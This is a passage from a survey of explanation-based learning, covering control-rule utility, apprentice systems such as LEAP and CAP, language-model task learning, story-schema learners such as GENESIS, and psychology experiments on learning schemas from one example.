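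Gratch and DeJong compared COMPOSER with four alternatives: Minton's method, a filter that accepted only nonrecursive rules, a combination of the two, and PALO, a statistical test by Greiner and Cohen that requires stronger evidence before adopting a rule. All of them chose from rules proposed by the same learning component. In each of three domains, the programs trained on 100 problems and then solved 100 more, with results averaged over eight trials. After this training, no other method produced a faster planner than COMPOSER in any domain. In one domain COMPOSER adopted no rules, apparently because none would have helped, while Minton's method, the filter and the combination made the planner much slower.

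PALO adopted no rules within 100 problems, so Gratch and DeJong ran it once in each domain with up to 10,000 problems. With the extra training, it beat COMPOSER in one domain, but it took far longer to learn.

The nonrecursive filter did worst in all three domains. The best rules were nonrecursive, but so were many harmful ones, including the rule that caused most of the slowdown in the domain where COMPOSER adopted no rules. This is evidence that being nonrecursive is not enough to make a rule worth keeping, but it is not evidence against STATIC, which generates its own rules. Gratch and DeJong had chosen two of the domains because earlier methods had failed there, so the results do not show how often those methods fail in general.

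COMPOSER's cautious testing slows training, because the system spends time checking every candidate rule without benefiting from any of them. The testing also can't properly evaluate a rule for preferring one option over another, because the preferred option may lead to a part of the search that PRODIGY never explored.

A program can also limit when it uses its rules. In *The Effect of Rule Use on the Utility of Explanation-Based Learning* (1989), Mooney found that unrestricted use of learned rules eventually worsened performance, whereas restricting their use improved it overall. The search strategy also made a substantial difference, which helps explain why earlier experiments disagreed about whether EBL saves time.

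### Program libraries and agent memories

A similar trade-off arises in program-library learning, where a system saves useful fragments of its solutions as new functions and builds later programs from them. DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021, adds a fragment if doing so reduces the total length of the library and the solutions.

A larger library shortens the programs but gives the search more options at each step. With 10 functions, there are a million possible sequences of six. If 10 more functions reduce the solution to three steps, there are only 8,000 sequences to consider. If they reduce it only to five, there are 3.2 million, so the larger library makes the search harder. A system that learns which functions to try first can avoid much of this extra search, just as PRODIGY could with good control rules.

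Some agents based on language models also store what they have done. Voyager, a 2023 Minecraft agent, saved working programs as skills and retrieved the five whose descriptions best matched its current task. Other agents save workflows, which are general descriptions of the steps that completed an earlier task, and add them to the model's instructions.

Such an agent avoids the kind of matching that slowed Soar because it does not check every condition of every stored skill. But the model has to read whatever the search returns, and a similar description does not guarantee that a skill will work in the new situation. A poor control rule in PRODIGY mainly wasted time, whereas an unsuitable workflow could lead an agent to do the wrong thing, so Minton's formula would need another term for the harm from those mistakes. This is inferred from the design of the memories, not measured. Measuring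 it would require running the same agent with no memory, with everything stored, and with only selected items, then comparing errors as well as running time.

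## Learning by watching an expert work

Soar and PRODIGY learned from problems they solved themselves, whereas a learning apprentice learns from problems a person solves. This kind of assistant makes suggestions as the person works, lets them override any of these, and treats each override as a training example. Overrides are informative because they show what the person wanted where the program would have done something else.

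Tom Mitchell called for research on apprentice programs, which learn by watching an expert work, in a 1983 lecture at the main international AI conference. These programs ease the bottleneck in building expert systems. They also require little of the expert, who, as DeJong and Mooney point out, does not need to know how the program works inside. The program's task is harder than the expert's, because it must work out the purpose of each step and may have to infer steps it did not see.

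### A circuit made of NOR gates

In 1985, Mitchell, Sridhar Mahadevan and Louis Steinberg described LEAP, an apprentice meant to work inside VEXED, a program for designing digital circuits. A designer specifies what a circuit must do, and VEXED lists the ways it knows of splitting the circuit into smaller modules. The designer chooses one or draws a different one, then does the same for each smaller module, and LEAP learns from what the designer draws.

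The 1985 example uses the same circuit as the EGGS example, a module that must compute "(*a* or *b*) and (*c* or *d*)". VEXED suggests the obvious design, in which two OR gates feed an AND gate. The designer rejects it and draws three NOR gates, each of which computes "not (*p* or *q*)", with two feeding the third.

LEAP begins by verifying that the new circuit does what the specification requires. It writes down what the three gates compute together and simplifies the result:

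```
not( not(a or b) or not(c or d) )
  =  not(not(a or b)) and not(not(c or d))     De Morgan's law
  =  (a or b) and (c or d)                     double negation
```

The logic is correct, but a real gate also needs its inputs to have valid voltages and stay steady for long enough. LEAP carries each gate's operating conditions back to the circuit's inputs by goal regression, as EBG works back through a proof. Suppose each gate takes 10 nanoseconds to respond and the rest of the design needs a steady output from 50 nanoseconds onwards. The last gate's inputs must then be steady from 40 nanoseconds, and the inputs to the whole circuit from 30.

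In the designer's circuit, the inputs may have been steady from the start, and the specification may include many other details about them. LEAP keeps only the conditions that the gates impose, so the resulting rule applies to any four signals that meet those conditions.

The rule is still tied to one function, "(*a* or *b*) and (*c* or *d*)". Mahadevan's method for generalizing the circuit itself is called verification-based learning, because the explanation it generalizes is the verification. As EGGS also found, the proof holds whatever is inside the two pairs of parentheses, so LEAP can put *A* and *B* there:

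```
if    a module must compute "A and B"
and   its signals meet the gates' operating conditions
then  one option is to build a module for "not A" and
      a module for "not B", and connect both to a NOR gate
```

The next designer might need "(*a* and *b*) and not *c*". Here "not *A*" is a single NAND gate and "not *B*" is just *c*, so the rule gives a two-gate circuit, even though the new function has no "or".

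### What the verification can't explain

LEAP can prove that the NOR circuit works, but the OR and AND gates would have worked too. The designer probably wanted a smaller circuit. VEXED's rules were for NMOS, a chip technology in which OR and AND gates are usually built as NOR and NAND gates, each followed by an inverter. With the standard designs for these gates, VEXED's suggestion takes 15 transistors and the designer's takes 9. None of this appears in the verification, so it is not in the rule.

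The Rutgers group deliberately limited VEXED's rules to describing correct ways to build a module and left the choice between them to the user. This made learning much easier, because LEAP could acquire a rule without also having to learn when to use it.

The separation had a drawback, which became clear when about ten teams of students used VEXED for homework in a chip design class. Most finished their circuits, but some of the circuits used far more transistors than necessary. VEXED had offered only correct steps, but the students had chosen badly among them, and an apprentice that adds more correct options makes that choice harder.

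LEAP was unfinished when the 1985 paper appeared. That year, Dietterich and colleagues described it as under very active development and expected it to be the precursor of a generation of apprentices. LEAP's first version was nearly complete in 1987. VEXED then had about 50 rules, and its builders estimated that professional designers would need fewer than 1,000. Speed was a more serious obstacle, because for a circuit of about 20 modules, VEXED took five to ten minutes after each step to work out how the step affected the rest of the design.

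In 1993, Mahadevan, Mitchell and colleagues published test results for LEAP in *An Apprentice-Based Approach to Knowledge Acquisition*. LEAP could learn a significant part of a set of circuit rules that people had written by hand. This is good evidence that verification-based learning recovers useful rules, at least in a field with an exact theory. It is weaker evidence about whether designers would produce better circuits with LEAP.

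### Determinations

By 1993 LEAP could also learn which of two workable designs to recommend. It used determinations, statements that some features of a thing fix another feature, without saying what the value is. Todd Davies and Stuart Russell had introduced them in the 1980s to justify reasoning by analogy. In symbols:

```
P determines Q   if, for all x and y,
                 P(x) = P(y) implies Q(x) = Q(y)
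```

Mahadevan and Tadepalli, in *Quantifying Prior Determination Knowledge Using the PAC Learning Model*, use the example that nationality determines language. A program given only this rule can't prove what language anyone speaks, but given an example of one Brazilian who speaks Portuguese, it can prove that all Brazilians do. The example supplies a missing fact, whereas in explanation-based generalization (EBG) the domain theory already implies everything the program learns.

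Mahadevan and Tadepalli calculate how much a determination is worth. If *N* is the number of possible answers that fit what the learner already knows, then this many random examples are enough to learn a good approximation:

```
m = (1/ε) × (ln N + ln(1/δ))
```

Here *ε* is the error rate the learner can tolerate and *δ* is the acceptable risk of exceeding it. Suppose a learner can distinguish a million descriptions of people, who come from 100 countries and speak 64 languages. Without the determination, it must consider every way of assigning a language to each description, or 64^1,000,000 possibilities. With an error rate of 10 percent and a risk of 5 percent, the formula gives about 42 million examples. With the determination, there are 64^100 possibilities, and about 4,200 examples are enough. A learner that could pick its own examples would need 100, one from each country.

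Real determinations are rarely so exact. Swiss citizens, for example, may speak German, French, Italian or Romansh. Mahadevan and Tadepalli therefore also study weaker versions, in which people of the same nationality share at least one language, or in which a few people are exceptions. Small changes to the definition greatly affect how many examples a learner needs. Their paper *On the Tractability of Learning from Incomplete Theories* examines five kinds of determination that allow no exceptions and finds that only two of them let a program learn efficiently.

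LEAP used determinations to extend its partial theory of what circuits cost and to learn rules for ranking designs. For example, a programmer might state that a gate's type and the chip technology determine its cost. LEAP can then infer the cost of every NMOS NOR gate from one whose cost it knows. When it knows enough costs, it can explain the designer's choice by proving that the NOR circuit is cheaper, and generalize that proof in the usual way.

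The weak point is the determination. A designer may have used NOR gates because another part of the chip already produced "not (*a* or *b*)", so the choice had little to do with the price of gates. If the determination ignores the rest of the chip, LEAP will learn, with a valid proof, a preference that holds only in some circuits. LEAP can show that the designer's choice is consistent with saving money, but it can't show that saving money was the reason.

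### When the apprentice can't follow the expert

LEAP needs enough knowledge to verify what the designer did. ODYSSEUS, which David Wilkins developed at Stanford University in the 1980s, watched doctors diagnose patients and tried to explain each question they asked, using an expert system's medical knowledge and general diagnostic strategies. It learned when one of these explanations failed.

Suppose a doctor who suspects migraine asks whether bright light bothers the patient. One general strategy is to test a suspected disease by asking about a symptom that would be evidence for it. ODYSSEUS has the suspected diagnosis but no rule connecting migraine with sensitivity to light, so it can't use this strategy to explain the question. It searches for a single addition to its knowledge that would complete the explanation, and finds "sensitivity to light is evidence for migraine". The doctor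 may have had another reason for asking, so ODYSSEUS checks the proposed rule against separate evidence, such as a collection of solved cases, before adding it.

LEAP learns rules that follow from its existing theory. ODYSSEUS instead infers what its theory lacks, on the assumption that the expert is acting sensibly. This inference can be wrong even if all of ODYSSEUS's existing knowledge is correct, whereas a rule learned by LEAP can be wrong only if LEAP's theory contains an error.

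The approach also requires the program to have the expert's strategies. Wilkins could rely on this because the expert system kept its strategies, which apply to diagnosis in general, separate from its facts about particular diseases. If the doctor had used a strategy that ODYSSEUS lacked, the program might have wrongly treated this as a gap in its medical knowledge.

Another apprentice program started from its own mistakes. It worked with the Dipmeter Advisor, an expert system that the oil services company Schlumberger used to interpret measurements from wells. Dietterich and colleagues explain that each of the Advisor's rules came with a justification, which helped the apprentice find the cause of a wrong answer. It never considered rules that were true by definition, and considered rules backed by geological theory only when it could find no other cause. It could also dismiss the case as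 an outlier. When it found a faulty rule, it opened an editor for the expert to make the correction.

### Learning someone's habits

Mitchell's next apprentice, CAP ("Calendar Apprentice"), learned without constructing explanations. It helped to schedule meetings at Carnegie Mellon University, where a secretary began using it in June 1991 to manage a faculty member's calendar. For each new meeting, CAP suggested details such as the length, place, day and time. The user could accept a suggestion or type something else, and either way CAP got a training example without extra work for the user.

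CAP learned from these examples by induction, so in EBL terms it was a similarity-based learner. Each night it searched recent meetings for features that predicted the user's choices and turned them into rules. For example, it might learn that meetings with a particular group of students last an hour and take place in a particular room. In early tests on two features of meetings, the learned rules were about as accurate as handwritten ones. By 1994, after about five user-years of experience, CAP had learned several thousand rules.

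The change of method makes sense because no general theory implies that a professor likes to see students on Tuesday afternoons, whereas Boolean logic and the behavior of gates are enough to prove that the NOR circuit works. A programmer could write the professor's habits down as a domain theory, but those habits are what CAP was supposed to learn.

The usual objections to induction also mattered less for CAP. A busy calendar produces many examples, so CAP had less need to learn from one. Mistakes did little harm because the user saw each suggestion before it took effect, whereas a faulty circuit rule could end up in many designs before anyone noticed.

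Without explanations, however, CAP could not detect when a rule had stopped being true. Its accuracy dropped when a new semester changed people's timetables and recovered as it collected new examples. A person who knew the students came on Tuesdays because of a Tuesday seminar would have expected the change as soon as the seminar moved.

Many office tasks also require more than filling in the blanks on a form. To arrange a visit, an assistant may have to book a room before it can send an invitation that names the room. *An Intelligent Personal Assistant for Task and Time Management* (Myers, Berry and colleagues, 2007) describes PExA, a system that combined calendar management with the ability to learn new procedures while in use. A procedure depends on the order of its steps and the information passed between them, and explanations are well suited to capturing both.

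### Teaching a task by talking and showing

LEAP and CAP were each built to help with a kind of task specified in advance. In interactive task learning, by contrast, a person teaches a robot or a program a new task, including its goal. The teacher can give instructions, demonstrate, answer questions and correct mistakes.

Shiwali Mohan and John Laird applied EBL to this problem in *Learning Goal-Oriented Hierarchical Tasks from Situated Interactive Instruction* (2014). Their Soar-based robot could learn what it means to "store" an object. The teacher explained that the object should end up in the pantry with the door closed, and then gave the steps: open the pantry, put the object in, and close the pantry.

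The robot already knows what each action requires and changes, so it can explain why the steps work. It must open the pantry because it can't put anything through a closed door, and close it afterward because the teacher told it to. The explanation doesn't involve the object's color. After one lesson, the robot can store other objects, and it can skip the first step if the pantry is already open. Mohan and Laird found that the robot generalized quickly and transferred what it learned to tasks with a similar structure.

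The teacher still had to give a lot of instruction. In *Improving Knowledge Extraction from LLMs for Task Learning through Agent Analysis* (2024), James Kirk, Robert Wray and colleagues used a language model to supply much of it. Their Soar agent prompts the model for several answers to a question, such as where a mug on the counter should go. The agent rejects or repairs answers that contain words it can't interpret, refer to things that aren't in the room, or call for actions it can't perform.

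With this checking, the agent completed 77 to 94 percent of its tasks after one attempt at learning and without human oversight. When a person could approve or reject its choices, it completed all the tasks. The remaining failures resemble the gap in LEAP's knowledge, because the agent can check that an answer is feasible but not that it matches the owner's preferences, such as where the mugs belong in the kitchen.

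Other systems use no symbolic theory. In *LearnAct* (2025), Guangyi Liu and colleagues taught language-model agents to operate phone apps by showing them how a person had done a similar task. One component describes what each tap or swipe in a demonstration accomplished. Another retrieves the demonstrations most relevant to a new task, and a third uses them to decide what to do.

In tests on recorded tasks, a single demonstration raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro from 19.3 to 51.7 percent. In live tests with another model, UI-TARS, the demonstrations raised the success rate from 18.1 to 32.8 percent. The descriptions partly serve as explanations, because they connect each action to a purpose. But a model guessed these reasons from the screen, and no proof connects them to the result. Both models are old by late-2026 standards, so the size of the improvement is a better guide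 to the method than the final scores.

The robotics company Physical Intelligence has returned to using overrides as training data. Its model π\*0.6, from November 2025, controls a robot using camera images and instructions in ordinary language. It first learns from demonstrations, then practices while a person stands by to take over when it makes a mistake. Training treats the person's corrections as good actions and rates the robot's own actions by whether they made success more likely than expected. On some of the hardest tasks, including making espresso and folding laundry, this training more than doubled the work the robot completed in a given time and roughly halved its failure rate.

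LEAP could turn one correction into a general rule because it could use a theory of circuits to work out which details mattered. π\*0.6 has no such theory of coffee machines, so it has to learn from repeated practice which details of a correction matter. But nobody has to write down how a coffee machine works before the robot can start to learn.

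## Understanding stories by inferring what characters want

LEAP knew what the circuit designer was trying to build because it had the specification. A program that reads stories has to work out what each character is trying to do, since writers leave out motives that any reader can supply. In *Learning Schemata for Natural Language Processing*, Mooney and DeJong (1985) presented a program that infers these motives and learns new schemas from them. The program, GENESIS, is best known for what it learned from this story about a kidnapping:

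Fred is a millionaire and Mary's father. John approaches Mary, who is wearing blue jeans. He points a gun at her, tells her to get into his car, drives her to his hotel and locks her in his room. He then telephones Fred, says he has Mary, and offers to release her if Fred gives him $250,000 at a restaurant called Trenos. Fred pays, and John lets Mary go.

### Linking actions to goals

The story gives the events in order but leaves out most of the connections between them. GENESIS fills these in with five kinds of link:

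| Link | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | An action requires a state | John must be holding Mary before he can offer to release her |
| Effect | An action produces a state | Capturing Mary means that John is holding her |
| Motivation | A state gives someone a reason to act | Fred pays because he wants Mary free more than he wants the money |
| Inference | One fact implies another | Fred is Mary's father, so he is her parent |
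| Component | An action is part of a larger plan | Pointing a gun is part of threatening someone |

GENESIS infers that Fred cares about Mary, which is never stated in the story, from general rules: a father is a parent, a parent has a close relationship with the child, and people value the freedom of those close to them more than money. It also infers that John believes Fred has $250,000 and would rather have Mary back than keep the money, because John's offer would not make sense otherwise.

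In GENESIS, these chains of reasons end at thematic goals, such as getting money and staying free, which the program assumes everyone has. Ellman explains that GENESIS treats an explanation as complete when every deliberate action either achieves a thematic goal or belongs to a plan that does. John points the gun to get Mary into the car, drives her to the hotel to hold her there, and holds her so that he can trade her for money. The explanation can stop there because getting money is a thematic goal.

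### From the story to a schema

The finished explanation, together with the one fact that turns out to be irrelevant, contains 36 statements about the characters and events. DeJong and Mooney describe how GENESIS reduces them to 16:

1. It removes anything that did not help John get the money. Only the blue jeans go at this stage.
2. It removes the details of plans for which it already has schemas, including the gun, the car and the locked room.
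3. It removes facts that matter only because they imply something more general. Fred no longer has to be Mary's father, as long as the two are close, and John no longer has to use a telephone.
4. It uses EGGS, the Illinois group's method for generalizing proofs, to replace the particular people and the sum of money with variables.

In simplified form, the resulting schema is:

```
Roles      kidnapper, captive, payer, ransom

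Requires   the captive is free at the start
           the payer has the ransom
           the payer and the captive are close
           the kidnapper believes that the payer has the ransom
           and is close to the captive
           the kidnapper wants the ransom

Steps      the kidnapper captures the captive
           the kidnapper tells the payer
           they exchange the captive for the ransom

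Result     the kidnapper has the ransom
```

The captive could be the payer's husband or an old friend, and the payer need not be a millionaire. But the kidnapper must capture someone the payer cares about, because otherwise nothing would explain the payment.

A story also presents its events in one order, even when some of them could happen in another. In 1988 Mooney extended EGGS to generalize the order of steps as well, and some of his examples were stories.

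### Deciding what deserves a schema

In *A General Explanation-Based Learning Mechanism and Its Application to Narrative Understanding*, Mooney (1988) says that GENESIS stores a schema from a story only when a character achieves an important goal by combining actions in an unfamiliar way. It would not store one from a second ordinary kidnapping story, because it could explain that story with the schema from the first.

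DeJong had earlier distinguished several ways in which a story can be new. One is to combine familiar schemas, as a kidnapping story does with theft and bargaining. Thieves usually want what they steal, but a kidnapper takes someone only to trade them.

Another is to pursue what is normally a side effect. In DeJong's example, a woman turns a man down, then becomes jealous and accepts after he starts seeing someone else. A friend of his who has the same problem tells the woman he likes that he is about to ask someone else out. Unlike the first man, the friend only announces a date. He has understood that jealousy changed the first woman's mind, and that an announcement may be enough to make someone jealous.

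A character can also turn something that usually just happens, such as inheriting money when a relative dies, into a plan. In another of DeJong's stories, a man with a failing business poisons his rich grandfather's wine and inherits millions.

The program must also decide how general to make the schema. Mitchell and colleagues point out that John's actions are an example of kidnapping, of bargaining for money, and of bargaining for wealth. To fit the story into their own framework, they define the target concept roughly as follows:

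```
way-to-get-rich(actions, x)   means   x is not wealthy now, and
                                      x is wealthy after the actions
```

All three descriptions satisfy this definition, so the program can't choose which to store from the proof alone. A schema for bargaining for money would also cover selling a car, and it would help little with the next kidnapping story because it would not lead the program to expect a captive or a frightened relative. A schema that required a millionaire's daughter and a restaurant would hardly ever apply.

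DeJong's criteria were whether the schema would help with future stories, whether its preconditions were easy to meet, and whether it achieved the goal more efficiently than existing schemas. The first criterion requires guessing what the program will read, and one story provides little evidence for that guess.

In practice, much of the answer depends on the schemas GENESIS already has, since they determine which details it can drop.

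### What GENESIS learned

GENESIS learned four schemas: kidnapping for ransom, arson for insurance money, murder for an inheritance, and a police officer posing as a prostitute to trap people who solicit. Ahn and colleagues report that each schema let the program explain stories it could not explain before.

Ellman describes a test in which GENESIS read a new story and failed to answer some questions about it. After learning the kidnapping schema from another story, it read the new one again and answered those questions. If a writer mentions only that someone seized a banker's son and later collected a suitcase of cash, a reader with the schema can infer a ransom demand.

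Ellman adds that a program better at reasoning about plans could have made these inferences without the schema. GENESIS could do little of this reasoning and could not have carried out the search required, so it needed a story that spelled out most of the steps before it could handle one that skipped them.

The schema also helped GENESIS learn words. In a 1987 paper, Mooney showed the system forming provisional definitions of "kidnap", "kidnapper" and "ransom" from the same story that taught it the schema. Earlier models of word learning generally assumed that the learner already had the concept and only needed its name.

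These demonstrations cover only a handful of short stories, so they do not show how often GENESIS would succeed on stories its builders had not prepared for. Ahn and colleagues wrote new stories to test whether people learn as GENESIS does, but they had to work out the expected schemas by hand because the stories were too complex for a full formal analysis.

### When other characters fight back

The kidnapping schema leaves out the important fact that kidnappers tend to get caught. Researchers use the term counter-planning for other characters' efforts to defeat a plan. A program could try to anticipate these efforts by considering everyone who might object to a plan and everything they might do about it. This would take far too long even for a simple plan, so GENESIS did not model counter-planning.

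*Extending Explanation-Based Learning* (Chien, 1987) proposed keeping this simplification and repairing the schema when a story shows it to be wrong. Chien's program, ARIES, extended GENESIS. In its main example, Alan captures Nancy, the daughter of a wealthy businessman, and releases her for $50,000. The next day the police arrest him at his cottage. Nancy, who saw his face when he captured her, testifies against him, and he goes to prison.

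The existing schema explains how Alan got the money but not how he lost his freedom. Because staying free is a thematic goal, the loss prompts ARIES to look for a cause:

- Alan had to be where Nancy was in order to capture her, so she could see his face and later identify him.
- Being captured made Nancy dislike Alan, so she was willing to testify.
- The police were holding Alan, so he could stand trial. Holding someone captive is a serious crime, so the court sent him to prison.

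The first two causes come from the kidnapping plan itself, so ARIES treats the arrest as a weakness of the plan. It generalizes the explanation and attaches it to the kidnapping schema, along with a record of who might act against the kidnapper and under what conditions.

If the next kidnapper wears a mask, the original schema treats the mask as irrelevant, like the blue jeans. With the addition, the program can explain that the mask prevents the victim from identifying the kidnapper. It learned to recognize this precaution from an earlier example of what happens when a kidnapper doesn't take it.

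ARIES could add to an explanation but not correct one that was wrong. It stored the danger of a witness under kidnapping and could not work out that a witness is just as dangerous to a robber. It also needed the plan to be completed. If the victim escaped before any ransom demand and the police then arrested the kidnapper, ARIES could not infer that the kidnapper had wanted a ransom.

The system was also unfinished. A first version carried out three of the four steps, from detecting a failure to generalizing it, but ran separately from GENESIS. Chien was still building the version that would connect to it.

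### Noticing patterns first

Pazzani's program OCCAM also learned that witnesses are a problem for kidnappers, but it started from similarities between stories. According to Chien, OCCAM read about several kidnappings of infants, compared them with a failed kidnapping in which the victim had testified, and produced the explanation that infants can't testify. It then stored infant kidnapping as a special case of kidnapping.

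OCCAM used the similarity to decide where to look, and the explanation to justify treating the similarity as important. A program that looks only for similarities can easily generalize from coincidences. *Creativity and Learning in a Case-Based Explainer* (Schank and Leake, 1989) describes IPP, an earlier program that read newspaper stories about terrorism. IPP learned that kidnap victims in Italy were usually businessmen, a sensible conclusion from the news of the time. But after reading about two bombings in India that each killed two people, it concluded that bombings in India always kill two people.

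Chien objected that OCCAM needs several similar stories, whereas ARIES can learn from one. But OCCAM could also learn some of the rules needed for later explanations from regularities it observed. In GENESIS, a person had to supply those rules.

### Adapting an old explanation

Schank and Leake had a different complaint, that most explanation-based programs build every explanation from basic rules. This is slow when many rules might apply, and people don't seem to work this way. Someone explaining why a team lost will probably start with a familiar reason, such as tired, overconfident or injured players.

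Their program SWALE stores familiar explanations as explanation patterns. When something in a story does not fit its expectations, it retrieves a pattern, changes the parts that don't fit, and stores the new version. One pattern, "killed for the insurance money", includes:

- the kind of event it explains, which is an early death
- signs that it may apply, such as heavy insurance and relatives who did not love the victim
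- the beliefs that connect the motive to the death
- a rule of thumb that sums up the plan
- earlier cases that it explained.

The program is named after Swale, a champion racehorse that died suddenly in 1984. A horse has no heirs, so the insurance pattern does not fit its death without a change. Replacing the heir with the owner produces the hypothesis that the owner killed Swale for the insurance money. An investigator would still have to check whether this was true.

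SWALE's explanations are therefore weaker than the proofs in GENESIS, and Schank and Leake accept that a pattern may even be irrational. While canvassing for an anti-war candidate, one of them met a man who argued that he had fought in the Second World War and now it was the younger generation's turn. This is a poor reason for a war, but a program that had it as a pattern could make sense of the man's behavior, while a program that accepts only valid reasons will have trouble with characters like him.

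### Choosing between motives

GENESIS could form new combinations of the plans its programmers had described, but it could not recognize or discover kinds of goals or plans they had left out. Without a rule about revenge, for example, it could not have explained a kidnapping for revenge, however clearly the writer described the grudge.

Even with a complete list, several goals can explain one action. If the kidnapping story stopped when John locked the door, he might want money, revenge or the release of a friend from prison. The ending shows that he probably wants money, since he demands it and lets Mary go when he gets it. GENESIS usually has this kind of evidence because it learns from plans that have already succeeded. The police would not have it if they were trying to work out John's purpose while Mary was still in the room. An action can also have more than one purpose. In Schank and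 Leake's insurance pattern, the killer wants both to get the money and to harm the victim.

Later researchers treated the problem as abduction, or reasoning from an effect back to its likely cause. Ng and Mooney (1990) proposed preferring the explanation that makes the text most coherent. In *Bayesian Logic Programs for Plan Recognition and Machine Reading*, Raghavan (2012) combined logical rules with probabilities to infer people's plans from a partial record of their actions.

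An example with invented figures shows how probabilities help. Suppose a program considers only two motives for a kidnapping, and starts by giving ransom a 30 percent chance and revenge a 70 percent chance. It then learns that the kidnapper has telephoned the victim's rich father. If it expects such a call in 90 percent of kidnappings for ransom and 10 percent of those for revenge, the probability of ransom becomes:

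```
(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.79
```

The program now rates ransom as the more likely motive without ruling out revenge. But it still gives no weight to any motive missing from its list, and someone has to supply the figures or the data to estimate them.

Language models do not need a handwritten list, because they learn about motives from large amounts of text. *TellMeWhy* (Lal, Chambers, Mooney and colleagues, 2021) tested how well the models of the time could use this knowledge. Its dataset contains more than 30,000 questions about why characters in short stories did what they did, with answers that people wrote in their own words. For about a third of the questions, the answer is not in the story. "Why did Fred give John the money?" would be such a question if the expected answer were that Fred loved his daughter.

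The models did far worse than people, especially on questions whose answers were not in the story. GENESIS relied on its rules about parents and money to answer such questions. Language models have improved greatly since 2021, so these results don't show how well current models would do.

A high score would also not show how a model reached its answers. GENESIS's answer comes from a network of causes that a person can inspect and that the program can generalize into a schema. A language model can give the same answer because it often appears in similar stories. One way to check for this would be to change a single fact, such as by making Fred a stranger who owes John $250,000, and see whether the model still answers that he paid because he loved Mary.

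## Do people learn this way?

GENESIS formed a general schema for kidnapping from one story. Mooney and DeJong had built it as a learning program, not as a model of the mind, but in 1987 they joined the psychologists Woo-kyoung Ahn and William Brewer to test whether people can do the same. Ahn and colleagues point out that most psychologists assumed forming a schema takes at least two examples.

### Learning about a savings club

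The researchers needed stories about plans that students could follow but did not already know. One story describes a type of rotating savings club found in Korea and India. Four friends each want something that costs $240, but each has only $60 to spare every three months. They pool their money each time and draw lots to decide the order in which they receive it. Joe buys a car stereo in February, Sue a microwave in May, Tom a video recorder in August and Jane a CD player in November.

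A reader can work out why the friends agree to this. If they saved alone, each would have to wait until November. The club lets Joe buy nine months earlier, Sue six and Tom three, and Jane loses nothing. The plan works only if everyone pays the same amount, each round of payments covers one purchase, and there are as many meetings as members. The members also have to trust one another, because Joe could take his stereo and stop paying.

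Before the experiments, the researchers listed eight such constraints that the plan must meet and eight variables that can change, such as the number of members and the shops they use. They did the same for a confidence trick involving a fake bank examiner and a scheme for selling copies of a stolen collectible. They excluded data from students who had already heard of a plan and averaged the results over the three stories.

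| Task | Students | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the general method | 11 | Stated 84% of the constraints and treated 88% of the variables as open |
| Write a new story that uses the method | 8 who read a story, 7 who read a general description | Obeyed 90% and 87% of the constraints |
| Answer yes-or-no questions about the method | 10 who read a story, 7 who read a general description | 83% and 81% correct |
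| Answer questions a day later | 17 | 84% correct on the method, 60% on details of the story |

In the second and third experiments, some students read an abstract description of the plan instead of a story. Because this gave them the schema directly, the researchers took equal scores as a sign that the story readers had learned it too. One story reader wrote about four business associates who each put $25,000 a month into a pool to pay for a Porsche, a house in Switzerland, land in Illinois and a trip around the world.

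Many of the wrong answers in the third experiment came with good reasons. One student said that the number of meetings need not match the number of members, because the club could collect money every week and pay it out once a month. Of the reasons story readers gave for their wrong answers, 87 percent fitted a workable version of the plan.

The fourth experiment tested when people generalize. Students read one story and rated how good and useful the plan was. They did not expect a test. The next day they did better on questions about the general plan, such as whether it needs a particular number of people, than on questions about the story's details, such as whether the group had five members. The researchers concluded that the students had formed the schema while reading, because anyone working it out later from memory would need the details.

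The first experiment gives good evidence that students can extract a general plan from one story when asked. The constraint score is more informative than the variable score. The researchers counted a variable as open whenever a student didn't mention it, so even a very short description could score well on variables.

The comparisons between groups are weaker. The report of the experiments gives no significance tests, and experiments with groups this small could miss a real difference. For example, if the scores in the third experiment had a standard deviation of 10 points, the 95 percent confidence interval would extend about 10 points on either side of the observed 2-point difference.

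The memory result has other possible causes. A student who remembers only the gist of the plan can work out that it doesn't need exactly four people, but not how many people were in the story. Rating the plan's usefulness may also have prompted students to think about it in general terms.

### One story or two

In *Schema induction and analogical transfer* (1983), Gick and Holyoak had reached a different conclusion. They used the psychologist Karl Duncker's problem in which a doctor must destroy a stomach tumor with rays without harming the healthy tissue around it. One solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumor.

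Before seeing the problem, students read about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers down several roads at once. They rarely drew a general idea they could use from this one story. Summarizing it, reading a statement of the principle or seeing a diagram made little difference. Students did much better if they also read about a fire chief who has a circle of people throw buckets of water at a blaze together, and then described what the two stories had in common.

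Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), in *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, separated the effect of comparing stories from the effect of reading two. They divided 77 students into four groups. Students given only one relevant story also read an unrelated one. After trying the problem, all of them got a hint to use the stories.

| Relevant stories | Compared the stories? | Solved before the hint | Solved in total |
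|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Yes | 47% | 68% |
| Two | No | 16% | 74% |
| One | Yes | 16% | 53% |
| One | No | 25% | 30% |

In earlier studies, at most about 10 percent of similar students found the solution without reading any story. Before the hint, only the group that compared two relevant stories did clearly better than that.

Even this advantage was fragile. In another experiment, 97 students read two relevant stories and then spent half an hour on a questionnaire for a different study. Some tried the problem straight afterwards and others a week later. At most 11 percent of any group solved it before the hint, whether or not they had compared the stories. In later experiments, Catrambone and Holyoak restored the effect after a week's delay by using three stories, asking more detailed questions about them, and rewording the problem to stress what it shared with the stories.

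Ahn and colleagues replied that explanation-based learning (EBL) would not produce such an abstract idea from one example either. A program like GENESIS could learn from the first story that an army can capture a fortress by attacking from all sides at once. It would not learn a principle that covers both soldiers and rays, because its explanation would be about armies. This reply makes the two sets of results compatible, but limits the claim to schemas that stay close to the subject of the original story.

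The students also faced different tasks. Those in the savings club experiments knew which story the questions were about, whereas those with the tumor problem had to notice that a story about a fortress was relevant. In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) found that students who had read one story tended to produce the matching solution if they were given a hint to use it. Among students who had read two stories without comparing them, the hint raised the success rate from 16 to 74 percent. Many of these students could apply the idea but had not thought to. PRODIGY does not have this difficulty because it automatically checks its stored rules.

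### When readers lack the background

If people learn by explaining, they should learn little from an example they can't explain. Ahn and Brewer tested this in their 1988 paper *Similarity-Based and Explanation-Based Learning of Explanatory and Nonexplanatory Information*. They used a story about a potlatch, a ceremony among Indigenous peoples of northwestern North America in which a chief gives away valuables to gain status.

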